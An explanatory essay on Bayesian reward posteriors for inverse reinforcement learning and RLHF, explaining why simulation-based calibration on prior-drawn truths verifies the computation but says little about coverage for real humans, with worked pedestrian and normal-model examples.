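# What testing a reward posterior on prior-drawn truths can and cannot show about real humans

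## What is a reward posterior, and when is its uncertainty right?

A reward posterior is a probability distribution over what a person values, computed from choices the person has made. It represents those values as a reward function, a rule that gives every situation or outcome a number, higher for better. Researchers in robotics and machine learning estimate reward functions because writing them by hand is hard. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a congested motorway. A designer can easily reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but getting it to leave a safe gap in front and behind takes much more tuning. Recordings of drivers who already merge well are easier to get.

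Unlike a single best guess, a posterior includes a measure of uncertainty. For example, it might put 90% of its probability on the range from 2 to 5 for the value someone attaches to a quiet street. Whether that 90% is accurate is a separate question from whether the middle of the range is a good guess. Researchers often check the 90% by simulation. They invent people whose rewards follow the model's starting assumptions, simulate their choices in the way the model assumes people choose, and count how often the range contains the true value. "How often" has at least three meanings, and what the count shows about real people depends on which one is used.

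### From choices to a posterior

The two most common kinds of evidence are demonstrations and pairwise comparisons. In a demonstration, a person performs the task, and the data are the actions they take in each state. Inferring the reward from these actions is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward and finds good behaviour. In a pairwise comparison, the person sees two options and picks one. Developers of language models rely heavily on comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked who the South African president is and preferred an answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa to another model's answer, which was just "Jacob Zuma".

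Neither kind of evidence picks out one reward function. A function worth zero everywhere is consistent with any demonstration at all, as Arora and Doshi point out. Comparisons reveal only differences: add ten points to every answer and, as Liu and colleagues note, every predicted preference stays the same. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that the answer should be a distribution, and obtained it with Bayes' rule:

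P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

R is a candidate reward function, and D is the observed choices. P(R) is the prior, the distribution over reward functions assumed before seeing any choices. P(D | R) is the choice model, the assumed probability of those choices if R were the person's reward. Dividing by P(D) only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

Both inputs to the posterior are assumptions. Ramachandran and Amir take the reward to be "chosen from a (known) prior distribution" and suggest several priors: a uniform prior for an analyst with no view, a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states should matter little, and a Beta prior with peaks at both ends for tasks with a few valuable goals. The analyst chooses among them based on the structure of the task, without using data on what people value.

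For the choice model, they suppose that the person is trying to maximise total reward and acts by the same policy throughout. The probability of action a in state s is then

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q\*(s, b))

where Q\*(s, a) is the total reward to expect, with later rewards discounted, from taking a and acting optimally afterwards. The sum runs over all available actions b, and the likelihood of a whole set of demonstrations is the product of these terms. This choice model goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality. It has lasted: Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still call it standard.

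With only two options the sum has two terms, and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model of pairwise comparisons, which dates from 1952:

P(A chosen over B | R) = exp(β R(A)) / [exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−β (R(A) − R(B)))]

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the pattern to behaviour that hardly looks like a choice. For example, someone who switches a robot off has chosen that over letting it continue, and under the same formula that choice is evidence about the reward.

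The parameter β sets how closely choices track value. At β = 0 every option is equally likely to be chosen, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) observe in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work often left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it by rule of thumb.

For example, suppose a pedestrian can keep to the pavement or cut across a lawn, and only two reward functions are possible. A careful pedestrian values the pavement at 2 and the lawn at 0, while a hurried one values the pavement at 0 and the lawn at 1. The prior gives each reward function probability 1/2, β is 1, and the pedestrian keeps to the pavement.

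| Candidate reward | Prior | Probability of taking the pavement | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.50 | 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Hurried | 0.50 | 1 / (1 + e¹) = 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The last column divides each product by their sum, about 0.57. One choice has raised the probability of "careful" from 50% to 77%. The same choice would have raised it to 95% with β = 3 and left it at 50% with β = 0. The result also depends on the prior: an analyst who began with 20% on "careful" and kept β at 1 would end at 45%, and would still think the pedestrian was more likely hurried.

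Suppose the pedestrian was in a hurry and took the pavement by mistake. An analyst who assumed β = 3 assigns the truth a probability of 5%, and can't detect the error from the calculation. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that a higher assumed β concentrates the posterior on fewer reward functions, and that when the person has chosen badly, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They advise erring toward a lower β.

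### Three kinds of coverage

Real applications have a continuum of candidate rewards, so analysts summarise the posterior with a credible interval, a range that holds a stated share of the posterior probability, such as 90%. This definition depends only on the posterior, not on the true value. Coverage is how often the intervals built by a given procedure contain the true value. Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004), writing for particle physicists in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, stress that coverage is a property of the procedure, not of the single interval a measurement yields. They add that coverage can change with the true value, which is unknown in a real measurement.

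Coverage is how often a posterior's credible regions contain the true value, and it depends on which cases are included. Prior-averaged coverage is the rate over true values drawn from the model's own prior, with data generated by its own choice model. Fixed-truth coverage is the rate over repeated data sets with a single true value held fixed. Population coverage is the rate over real people, with the rewards they actually have and the ways they actually choose.

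An example from Harris and Breheny (2025), in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, distinguishes the three. Let θ be the strength of someone's preference for a quiet street over a fast one, negative if they prefer the fast one. The model gets one reading y of θ, with noise of standard deviation 1, and its prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. (A single reading stands in for a batch of choices to keep the arithmetic short.) The posterior is then normal with mean y/2 and standard deviation 0.71, and the 80% credible interval is y/2 ± 0.91. Because the posterior mean is always halfway between the reading and zero, the interval is well placed for people whose θ is near zero, but on average it is centred too close to zero for everyone else.

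For a given θ, the chance that the interval contains it is Φ(θ + 1.81) − Φ(θ − 1.81), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

| True θ | Fixed-truth coverage of the 80% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 93% |
| 1 | 79% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 3 | 12% |

Under the prior, values near zero are common and a value of 3 is rare. The average of these figures, weighted by the prior, is exactly 80%. Any correctly computed posterior has this property when the data follow its choice model.

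Population coverage depends on who the real users are. If half have θ = 1 and half have θ = 2, coverage is 61%. If their readings are also noisier than the model assumes, with a standard deviation of 2, coverage drops to 51% with the same interval procedure. A prior-drawn test would return 80% in both cases, because it takes its truths from the prior and its data from the choice model, not from these users.

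How reassuring a prior-averaged figure is therefore depends on how well one believes the prior describes people. Heinrich and colleagues called the average under a flat prior "of academic rather than practical interest", because very large values dominate it while physicists mostly care about small ones. The uniform prior, one of those Ramachandran and Amir propose, raises a similar worry, at least when the permitted range of rewards is wide.

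Population coverage doesn't require a prior. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2020) defines a closely related measure for a given list of true values, without assuming they were drawn at random. But population coverage is still an average, so it can hide poor coverage for some users. If nine in ten users have θ = 0 and the rest have θ = 3, population coverage in the example above is 85%, which is above the stated level, yet the interval misses the true value for users at θ = 3 almost nine times in ten. According to *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals* (2022), the fixed-truth coverage of a Bayesian interval can come arbitrarily close to zero for a value far from the centre of the prior. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) raises the same concern about language models, where good coverage averaged over many prompts and answers may mask poor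 coverage on particular ones.

### What systems do with the uncertainty

Most reward models for language models still give each answer a single score. Others attach an interval to the score. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich study that compares these methods, describes two main uses for them: choosing which comparisons to show human annotators, and steering the language model away from answers whose reward is uncertain. Both uses have counterparts in robotics.

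Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a robot learner that determines when it has seen enough demonstrations. After each one, it draws many reward functions from its posterior. For each reward function, it calculates how much its current plan would lose against the best possible plan, as a share of what acting at random would lose. It then computes a high-confidence bound on the 95th percentile of these losses and stops requesting demonstrations once the bound falls below a threshold, which was 0.3 in their study with 11 people. In a simple grid environment, the learner stopped after demonstrations in 22% of the states, while two cruder stopping rules needed 45% and 64%. This reduction depends on the upper tail of the posterior. If the posterior is too narrow around the wrong reward, the 95th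 percentile is too low and the robot stops early. When Trinh and colleagues mixed bad demonstrations into their simulations, wrong decisions to stop became more common, though they stayed under 5% until about a fifth of the demonstrations were bad.

Avoiding risk places a similar demand on the intervals. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, focus on medicine, where nobody can test half-trained policies on patients and a cautious system that imitates doctors needs a measure of how uncertain its inferred rewards are. For language models, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, analyse rules that penalise an answer in proportion to the variance of its estimated reward. They warn that the penalty helps only if the variance tracks the model's actual epistemic uncertainty. They also cite a scheme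 that sends uncertain cases to a stronger language model to judge. A human reviewer could fill the same role, and would see only the cases that the intervals mark as uncertain.

In each of these uses, an interval that is too narrow makes the system act when it should have asked. Bajgar and colleagues observed something close to this in an experiment on 100 random gridworlds, small maps in which every square has a reward. They gave each method five short demonstrations and checked how often its 90% credible intervals contained the true reward of a square. The share was 90% for their own method and 52% for the fast approximation introduced by Chan and van der Schaar. They then used each posterior to choose where to request further demonstrations, up to 30 times. Learning with the overconfident posterior stalled after ten requests, while their own method nearly matched a slower reference method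 that samples from the exact posterior.

The 52% result is useful because it reveals a bad approximation. The 90% result is harder to interpret. It is weak evidence about population coverage because the rewards in those gridworlds came from a Gaussian distribution and the simulated experts chose by the Boltzmann rule with β = 2.

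## Why does a correct posterior pass when the truths come from its own prior?

A prior-drawn test takes its true rewards from the prior and its data from the choice model. If the software computes the posterior correctly, the share of 90% credible intervals that contain the truth approaches 90% as the number of runs grows. This follows from the rules of probability alone, so it holds for any prior and any choice model, even if they don't describe real humans.

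### The proof

Suppose a program simulates 1,000 pedestrians like the one in the earlier example, who can keep to the pavement or cut across a lawn. Half are careful and half are hurried, as in the prior, and each takes a route with the probability that the Boltzmann choice model gives for β = 1.

| Simulated reward | Pavement | Lawn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 440 | 60 | 500 |
| Hurried | 134 | 366 | 500 |
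| Total | 574 | 426 | 1,000 |

Bayes' rule gave a 77% probability that a pedestrian on the pavement is careful. In the simulation, 440 of the 574 pedestrians on the pavement are careful, which is also 77%. For a pedestrian on the lawn, Bayes' rule gave an 86% probability of being hurried, and 366 of the 426 simulated pedestrians there are hurried, also 86%. The figures agree because the simulation fills each column by multiplying a prior probability by the probability of a choice, just as Bayes' rule does.

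In general, the chance that a run produces reward R and then data D is P(R) × P(D | R), the joint probability of the pair. Multiplying both sides of Bayes' rule by P(D) gives

P(R) × P(D | R) = P(D) × P(R | D)

The left side describes how the program made the pair, by drawing the reward first and then the choices. The right side describes drawing a data set with its overall probability P(D) and then drawing a reward from the posterior for that data set, which produces the same pairs equally often. So among the runs that produced a particular data set D, the true rewards follow the posterior for D.

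By definition, the 90% interval for D holds 90% of that posterior. It therefore contains the true reward in 90% of the runs that produced D. The same goes for every other data set, so averaging over them changes nothing:

prior-averaged coverage = Σ_D P(D) × 0.90 = 0.90

The proof needs a prior from which a program can draw, which rules out a flat prior over all numbers. It also needs rewards on a continuous scale, so that an interval can hold exactly 90% of the posterior probability. It uses no facts about people. The program uses a prior and a choice model to generate the pair, and the software uses a prior and a choice model to compute the posterior. Beyond these conditions, the proof requires only that the prior and choice model be the same in both steps.

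Reading the table along its rows gives different figures. An analyst who always names the more probable type will be right about 88% of careful pedestrians and 73% of hurried ones. On a street where everybody is hurried, the analyst's average stated confidence is 83%, but only 73% of the answers are right. The proof guarantees calibration only on average over the prior. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in 1934, set a stricter requirement. As Rubin explains in *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician* (2019), Neyman's definition requires at least the stated coverage under every truth separately, so it doesn't use prior weights.

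### The normal example

The same result takes a few lines of algebra when everything is normal. As before, θ is the strength of someone's preference for a quiet street, and the model has one noisy reading of it:

θ ~ N(0, 1),  y = θ + e,  e ~ N(0, 1)

The second number in each bracket is the variance, and the noise e is independent of θ. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives

exp(−θ²/2) × exp(−(y − θ)²/2) ∝ exp(−(θ − y/2)²)

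which is the shape of a normal distribution with mean y/2 and variance 1/2. The 90% credible interval is therefore y/2 ± 1.16.

To see how often it contains θ, divide the error of the posterior mean by the posterior's standard deviation:

z = (θ − y/2) / √(1/2)

Replacing y with θ + e turns the numerator into (θ − e)/2. Both θ and e have variance 1, so their difference has variance 2, and half their difference has variance 1/2. Dividing by √(1/2) makes z exactly standard normal. The interval contains θ when z lies between −1.645 and 1.645, which a standard normal variable does 90% of the time.

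In the simulation, the interval is just as reliable after an extreme reading as after an ordinary one. The reading is θ + e and the error is half of θ − e, and the sum and difference of two independent normal variables with equal variance are independent of each other. This depends on both variances being 1, as the analyst set them in the simulation.

Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, work through this example and then draw the truths from the posterior for one observed reading instead of from the prior, keeping the computation exact. After a reading of 1, the standardised errors have a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.87, where a calibrated posterior would give 0 and 1. The truths now centre on 0.5, and so do the new readings simulated from them, but the posterior mean is half of each reading, so it centres on 0.25. This happens even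 though the software and the model are correct, because the guarantee covers only truths drawn from the prior, and these were drawn from the model's own posterior.

### People who choose what they value least

Since the proof puts no condition on the choice model, even a clearly wrong one should pass. Suppose an analyst puts a minus sign in front of β, which assumes that people are most likely to choose what they value least. Under this model, careful pedestrians take the pavement 12% of the time and hurried ones 73% of the time. A simulation of 1,000 pedestrians puts 60 careful and 366 hurried ones on the pavement, so a pedestrian seen there is hurried with probability 86%. Bayes' rule with the same model also gives 86%, so the posterior passes the test. But when a real careful pedestrian takes the pavement because it is the better route, the posterior gives a 14% probability that the pedestrian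 is careful.

In the normal example, the inverted model is y = −θ + e, and its posterior is normal with mean −y/2 and variance 1/2. When the data are simulated from this model, the error θ + y/2 equals (θ + e)/2, which also has variance 1/2. The standardised error is therefore exactly standard normal, and the 90% intervals contain the simulated truths 90% of the time. For people whose rewards follow the prior perfectly but whose readings increase with reward, y = θ + e, the same intervals contain the truth only 54% of the time, and the posterior mean has the wrong sign for three people in four.

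Real data might not expose the mistake. The equation in the proof splits the joint probability into P(D), the overall distribution of the data, and the posterior. Little recounts in *Calibrated Bayes* (2006) that in 1980 the statistician George Box used the posterior to estimate the unknown quantity and P(D) to criticise the model, by checking whether the observed data looked like a plausible draw from P(D). Box's check uses real observations, which a prior-drawn test does not. But in the normal example, y has mean 0 and variance 2 under both the sensible model and the inverted one, so a histogram of real readings could match the prediction perfectly while the analyst still infers every preference backwards.

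### From a definition to a software test

Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, used the counting argument to explain what a posterior is. If we draw many possible truths from the prior, generate a data set from each, and discard every run whose data differ from the observed data, the remaining truths are draws from the posterior. In the pedestrian example, this means keeping the pavement column and ignoring the lawn.

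Rubin wanted frequencies for more than explanation, and his 1984 paper also covers calculations that tie Bayesian statements to the frequencies of real events. In a passage that Little quotes, Rubin asked statisticians to follow Bayesian principles but also to be "calibrated to the real world in practice". He valued frequency calculations because they make Bayesian statements "capable of being shown wrong by empirical test". A test on prior-drawn truths can show that a program is wrong, but it can't show that a statement about people is wrong, because it uses no observations of people.

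Cook, Gelman and Rubin (2006) later turned the argument into a test in *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles*. More and more statisticians were writing their own programs to sample from complicated posteriors, and few had a systematic way to find the bugs. Cook and colleagues proposed drawing parameters from the prior, drawing data from the model, and recording the share of the computed posterior that lies below the true value. They proved that if the software is correct, the distribution of this share approaches uniform between 0 and 1 as the number of posterior draws grows. As explained above, the truth is itself a draw from the posterior, so the chance that it falls within the lowest fraction x of the posterior is x. A central 90% interval contains the truth when the share lies between 0.05 and 0.95, so checking that the shares are uniform checks the intervals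 at every level together.

An experiment by Cook and colleagues shows that the test compares the fitting program with the program that generated the data. Their model of blood measurements from patients in a clinical trial included a time-squared term. They deliberately changed the square to a cube in the fitting program but kept the square in the program that generated the data. The test flagged the error after 20 simulated data sets, with an adjusted p-value of 7 × 10⁻²⁹. If they had used the cube in both programs, the proof guarantees that a correct sampler would have passed, whether or not the cube fit real patients' measurements. They warned that their method "should not be confused with model-checking strategies."

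Talts and colleagues (2018) later corrected the implementation, and their version, simulation-based calibration, is now standard. The user's guide for Stan, a program for Bayesian computation, gives the proof under the heading "Bayes is calibrated by construction". Cai and colleagues use the same phrase and add that the intervals attain their stated coverage "with respect to the prior". In their view, calibration is a concern only if the prior or the data model might be wrong, or if the computation might be faulty. For a reward posterior, the prior-drawn test checks the computation but assumes that the prior and the choice model describe people correctly.

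### Forecasters who are certain of their own calibration

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) contains a closely related theorem about a forecaster who states the probability of rain each day for the day after, and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast. The forecaster is coherent, which means that all the forecasts follow from a single probability distribution over everything that might happen. We can select days by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knew beforehand, such as choosing every day with a forecast close to 30%. Dawid proved that the forecaster must be certain, with probability 1, that if the selection goes on forever, the gap between the proportion of rainy days and the average forecast on the selected days will shrink to zero.

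The proof again uses the forecaster's own distribution. We score each day 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, then subtract the forecast. Given everything known the day before, the forecaster expects this difference to be zero, because the forecast is by definition the expected score. Differences of this kind can't keep building up in one direction, so their average shrinks towards zero. The same argument applies to credible intervals. A forecaster who gives a 75% interval for each day's maximum temperature in Denver must be certain that, in the long run, three quarters of the intervals will contain the actual temperature.

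Dawid thought this had "destructive implications for the theory of coherence". Suppose that on 80 of the last 100 days the temperature was above the forecaster's median, the value it was supposed to exceed half the time. Anyone else would conclude that the forecaster guesses too low. But according to the forecaster's own distribution, those days were equivalent to 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the chance of 80 or more heads is less than one in a billion. A coherent forecaster has to attribute the record to bad luck. Raising the next forecast to correct for the record would be incoherent, because the forecast already took the record into account.

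Coherence was supposed to characterise rational belief, yet it required forecasters to be certain that they would be well calibrated, which Dawid observed is rarely true in practice. It also conflicted with what Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, the principle that nobody should give probability zero to something that could happen, because miscalibration plainly can happen. Dawid found a version of the rule compelling and lost some confidence in coherence as a result.

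In a comment printed with Dawid's article, Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but didn't find its conclusion unreasonable, because coherence requires only internal consistency, not accuracy. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even one is coherent, though Kadane expected the weather to prove that person wrong soon. Kadane also doubted that anyone could write down the distribution the theorem assumes, since it has to specify in advance a response to every possible discovery. If someone did, Kadane argued, the distribution would already include the response to a bad run of forecasts, so there would be no reason to change it when one occurred.

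This is a fair defence of coherence, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim that a coherent person's confidence is evidence about the weather. The odd-and-even forecaster would do very well on a prior-drawn test, because the simulated weather would have rain on every odd-numbered day.

*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast always expects to be calibrated. Without that feedback, the forecaster expects calibration on a set of interchangeable events only if the events are independent in the forecaster's own view. Reward inference lacks this feedback, since nobody learns a user's true reward before moving on to the next user. The runs in a prior-drawn test are independent anyway, because the program draws a fresh truth each time from a prior that is known to be right. But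 if one wrong assumption about how real users choose could spoil all the intervals together, then whether one user's interval contains the truth is evidence about whether the next user's will. An analyst can then be coherent and still be unsure whether 90% of the intervals will contain the truth.

Dawid thought it doubtful, but not impossible, that some distribution could learn from its own record well enough to be calibrated whatever the weather did. Three years later, Oakes ruled this out in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. Whatever distribution the forecaster uses, the true probability of rain could depend on the forecast and always differ from it. For example, rain might have a 90% chance whenever the forecast is below one half and a 10% chance otherwise. On the days when the forecast is 30%, it then rains 90% of the time. No choice of prior can prevent this, because the rule applies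 to whatever forecast the prior produces.

Forecasts can still be well calibrated in practice despite Oakes's result, because weather isn't arranged to make forecasts fail and people don't choose in order to prove a reward model wrong. Dawid cites evidence that experienced weather forecasters are mostly well calibrated. Oakes's result rules out a guarantee of calibration that needs no assumption about the world, which a reader might mistakenly think a passed prior-drawn test provides.

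Dawid saw no dilemma for a statistical system, as opposed to a person. People use a medical diagnosis program only tentatively, and they change it or stop using it when its predictions clearly conflict with what happens to patients. A reward posterior is also a statistical system and should be treated the same way. But the conflict is hard to notice, because nobody can observe a person's reward function the way they can observe whether it rained. A badly calibrated reward posterior can therefore stay in use for years without a record that would discredit it.

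## What can a prior-drawn test detect?

Simulation-based calibration (SBC), the standard prior-drawn test, is good at finding software that computes the wrong posterior, and the pattern of its results often shows what kind of error the software makes.

### The algorithm

A simpler check is to choose one true value, simulate data from it, and see whether the posterior recovers it. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, show how this can mislead, using the same normal model as the street example. Suppose the true preference is 0 and the reading happens to be 2.1. The correct 80% interval runs from 0.14 to 1.96 and misses the truth. A program that mistakenly sets both variances to 10 instead of 1 gives an interval from −1.82 to 3.92, which contains the truth, so on this one run it looks better than the correct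 program.

SBC avoids the problem by using many truths and drawing them from the prior:

1. Draw a true reward from the prior.
2. Simulate choices from that reward with the choice model.
3. Give the choices to the software, and take L draws from the posterior it computes.
4. Count how many of the L draws are smaller than the truth. This count is the truth's rank, a whole number from 0 to L.
5. Repeat the first four steps N times, and plot a histogram of the N ranks.

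A reward function usually has many numbers, but ranking uses only one at a time. The analyst therefore picks quantities, such as the reward of one square on a map or the difference in reward between two routes, and makes a separate histogram for each.

If the software is correct, the truth and the L draws all come from the same posterior, as proved in the previous section. The truth is then equally likely to take any of the L + 1 places in the order, so the histogram is flat apart from chance variation.

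Cook and colleagues used the share of draws below the truth instead of the rank. With L draws, the share can be exactly 0 or 1, and these values become infinite when their test converts shares to normal quantiles. When Talts and colleagues applied this older procedure to a linear regression that Stan fits accurately, it falsely indicated serious errors.

Correlated draws can cause a similar false alarm. Most software for exact posteriors uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through parameter values step by step, so successive draws are similar. Similar draws tend to fall on the same side of the truth, which pushes the rank towards 0 or L even if the sampler is sound. Talts and colleagues therefore thin the chain, keeping only draws far enough apart to be nearly independent.

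The main drawback is computing time, since every run needs a new posterior. Talts and colleagues used 10,000 runs with 100 draws each in most of their experiments, but they note that even a few runs can reveal gross errors.

### Reading the histogram

The normal example shows what different errors look like. Each row of the table gives the share of ranks that would fall in each of three parts of the histogram, and the coverage of the 90% intervals.

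| Computed posterior | Lowest tenth of ranks | Middle fifth | Highest tenth | Shape | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 20% | 10% | Flat | 90% |
| Half the correct width | 26% | 10% | 26% | U | 59% |
| Twice the correct width | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | Hump | 99.9% |
| Correct width, centred one standard deviation too low | 1% | 12% | 39% | Rises to the right | 74% |

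A U shape means that the posterior is too narrow. The truth often lies above or below most of the draws, so its rank is close to 0 or L. A hump means that the posterior is too wide, so the draws usually surround the truth and its rank is near the middle. A slope means that the posterior is off-centre. If the posterior is centred too low, the truth tends to lie above most of the draws, which makes the ranks too high.

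The U and the hump are easy to swap. Talts and colleagues get the figures right, but in one sentence they write that over-wide posteriors push ranks "towards the extremes", which would produce a U, and then call the result a hump. In *Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025) correctly state that too many extreme values indicate overconfidence.

Chance variation can obscure small errors. With 1,000 runs sorted into ten equal bins, a correct program should put about 100 ranks in each bin, and 99% of the time a given bin will hold between roughly 76 and 124. A posterior 5% too narrow would put about 112 in each end bin, well within that range.

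Conversely, a statistically clear failure need not be large. In *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, Delaunoy (2024) used SBC to test four neural-network approximations on a toy problem, inferring the strength of gravity and the drag on a feather from the time the feather takes to fall. The test rejected three of the four at the 1% level. The one it rejected most firmly (p = 0.00003) was on average closer to the true posterior, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions, than the one it failed to reject. Delaunoy also warns that failing to reject an approximation doesn't make it trustworthy.

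A failed test doesn't locate the fault either. In one experiment, Talts and colleagues drew a regression coefficient from a prior with a standard deviation of 10, but fitted a model whose prior had a standard deviation of 1. The histogram was U-shaped even though the computation was exact. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that a failure means the simulator, the coded model and the sampling algorithm don't all agree, and the analyst has to work out which one is wrong.

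### Exposing a bad approximation

In the gridworld test from the first section, Bajgar and colleagues compared three ways of computing a reward posterior. ValueWalk is the slow reference method, which samples from the exact posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo. QVIRL, their own method, and AVRIL, the approximation by Chan and van der Schaar, are variational methods, which search a family of simple distributions for one close to the posterior.

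The program generated 100 maps of 8 × 8 squares, and a simulated Boltzmann expert gave five demonstrations of five steps each. Bajgar and colleagues checked how often the 90% intervals contained the true value, both for the reward of each square and for the probability of an expert's action.

| Method | Rewards inside the 90% interval | Action probabilities inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
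| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 91.0% |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 72.7% |

Inference used the same assumptions as the simulation, with one exception. The prior for each square was the normal distribution that had generated the rewards, and QVIRL used the β that had generated the choices. But after drawing the rewards, the program made the tenth of squares with the highest rewards terminal, so that reaching one ended the journey, and it made some other squares terminal at random. Terminal squares were therefore more likely to have high rewards, but the prior was the same for every square. This might explain why ValueWalk's 88.8% is three standard errors below 90%, although an imperfect sampler could also produce a gap of that size.

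AVRIL's 52.1% is far too low for either explanation, and Bajgar and colleagues trace it to the method's design. Many different plans could be best given the demonstrations, and each implies different rewards. AVRIL ties its reward posterior to a single estimate of the value of each action, which leaves out this source of uncertainty. A setting called λ controls how tightly the two are tied. On a small 3 × 3 map with λ at 0.2, the posterior standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five of the nine squares, where the correct figure was between 40 and 64. The intervals were also centred too close to the prior mean.

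The proper use of a prior-drawn test is to detect failures like AVRIL's. AVRIL's intervals fail even for simulated experts who satisfy every assumption behind the intervals, so there is no reason to trust the intervals for real people.

QVIRL's 90.1% shows that its approximation is accurate on average over these maps. But five demonstrations of five steps can visit at most 25 of the 64 squares. The demonstrations provide only indirect evidence about the other 39 or more, so the intervals for those squares depend heavily on the prior. Those intervals do well here partly because the simulated rewards come from that prior.

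Overconfident approximations are common in other fields too. In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) studied methods for scientific simulators that researchers can run but whose output probabilities they can't write down. They measured expected coverage, another name for prior-averaged coverage, using the smallest region that holds a given share of the computed posterior. Their seven test problems ranged from a toy example to gravitational waves from colliding black holes. Every method they tested was overconfident on at least one problem, and running more simulations didn't always help.

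Hermans and colleagues argue that a region that is too small is more harmful than one that is too large, because it can rule out a true theory rather than only failing to rule out false ones. They therefore count a method as acceptable when its expected coverage is at or above the stated level. Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks gave higher coverage than a typical single network, but the averages were still sometimes overconfident.

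Simulated truths can also help correct an approximation. Cai and colleagues deliberately made the posterior in the normal example three times too narrow, then used simulations from the prior to estimate how much to stretch it. Their estimate was a factor of 3.08. In a model of results from eight schools, a variational approximation gave intervals about half the correct width, but they needed stretching by about 2.5 because they were also off-centre. The corrected intervals had close to their stated coverage, but only on average over the prior.

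### Posteriors that ignore the data

Suppose a bug makes a program ignore the choices it receives, so that it always returns the prior. In the pedestrian example, it would report a 50% chance that a pedestrian is careful, whichever route the pedestrian took. Exactly 500 of the 1,000 simulated pedestrians are careful, so the reports would look perfectly calibrated. In the normal example, the program would always give the 90% interval from −1.645 to 1.645, which contains 90% of truths drawn from the prior. The ranks would also be uniform, because the truth and the posterior draws would both come from the prior.

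This can happen without a bug. When Bajgar and colleagues lowered AVRIL's λ from 0.2 to 0.1 on the 3 × 3 map, its posterior essentially reverted to the prior. Tuning λ to get 90% coverage could therefore produce a method that learns almost nothing from the demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues avoided this in their main comparison by choosing the λ that brought AVRIL's posterior closest to ValueWalk's on ten separate maps.

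For this reason, Bürkner and colleagues recommend checking sharpness as well as calibration. If two methods are equally well calibrated, the one with narrower intervals is better. In the normal example, the correct 90% interval extends 1.16 either side of its centre, compared with 1.645 for the prior.

Sharpness compares methods with each other, so on its own it doesn't reveal that a program has ignored its data. Modrák and colleagues showed that SBC can detect this error if the ranked quantity depends on the simulated data as well as the parameters. Earlier users had ranked only quantities that depend on the parameters alone, and many researchers believed that SBC could never detect the error.

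Of the 574 pedestrians who took the pavement, 77% are careful, compared with 14% of the 426 who took the lawn. A program that always reports 50% is too low for the first group and too high for the second, and these errors cancel only when we pool the groups. Modrák and colleagues prove that a wrong posterior for a quantity can pass only if its errors for some data sets exactly offset its errors for others.

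Splitting the simulations into groups leaves fewer runs in each, so Modrák and colleagues recommend ranking the likelihood instead, which is the probability of the simulated data given a parameter value. In the normal example, the likelihood is higher the closer θ is to the reading y. The true θ produced y, so it tends to be closer to y than a random draw from the prior is. If the program returns the prior, the true θ has a higher likelihood than about 70% of the draws on average. With a correct posterior the figure is 50%, because the posterior draws also depend on the reading.

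Modrák and colleagues tried this on a model with two correlated parameters and three data points. When the program returned the prior, the ranks of the parameters looked fine, but the likelihood showed a large discrepancy after a handful of simulations. When the program ignored one of the three data points, the discrepancy took about 20 simulations to show up reliably. With 20 data points and one ignored, it was still small after 1,000 simulations, because the computed posterior was almost correct. A program that drops one of a user's many choices might therefore pass the test, but the error would do little damage.

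The same technique can catch a posterior that has the right interval for every parameter but the wrong relationships between parameters. In another of their experiments, the two parameters had a correlation of 0.8 in the correct posterior, but the program treated them as independent. Each parameter passed the test on its own, but the likelihood quickly failed, as did the parameters' sum, difference and product. Treating the parameters as independent overstates the standard deviation of their difference by a factor of 2.2 and understates that of their sum by about a quarter.

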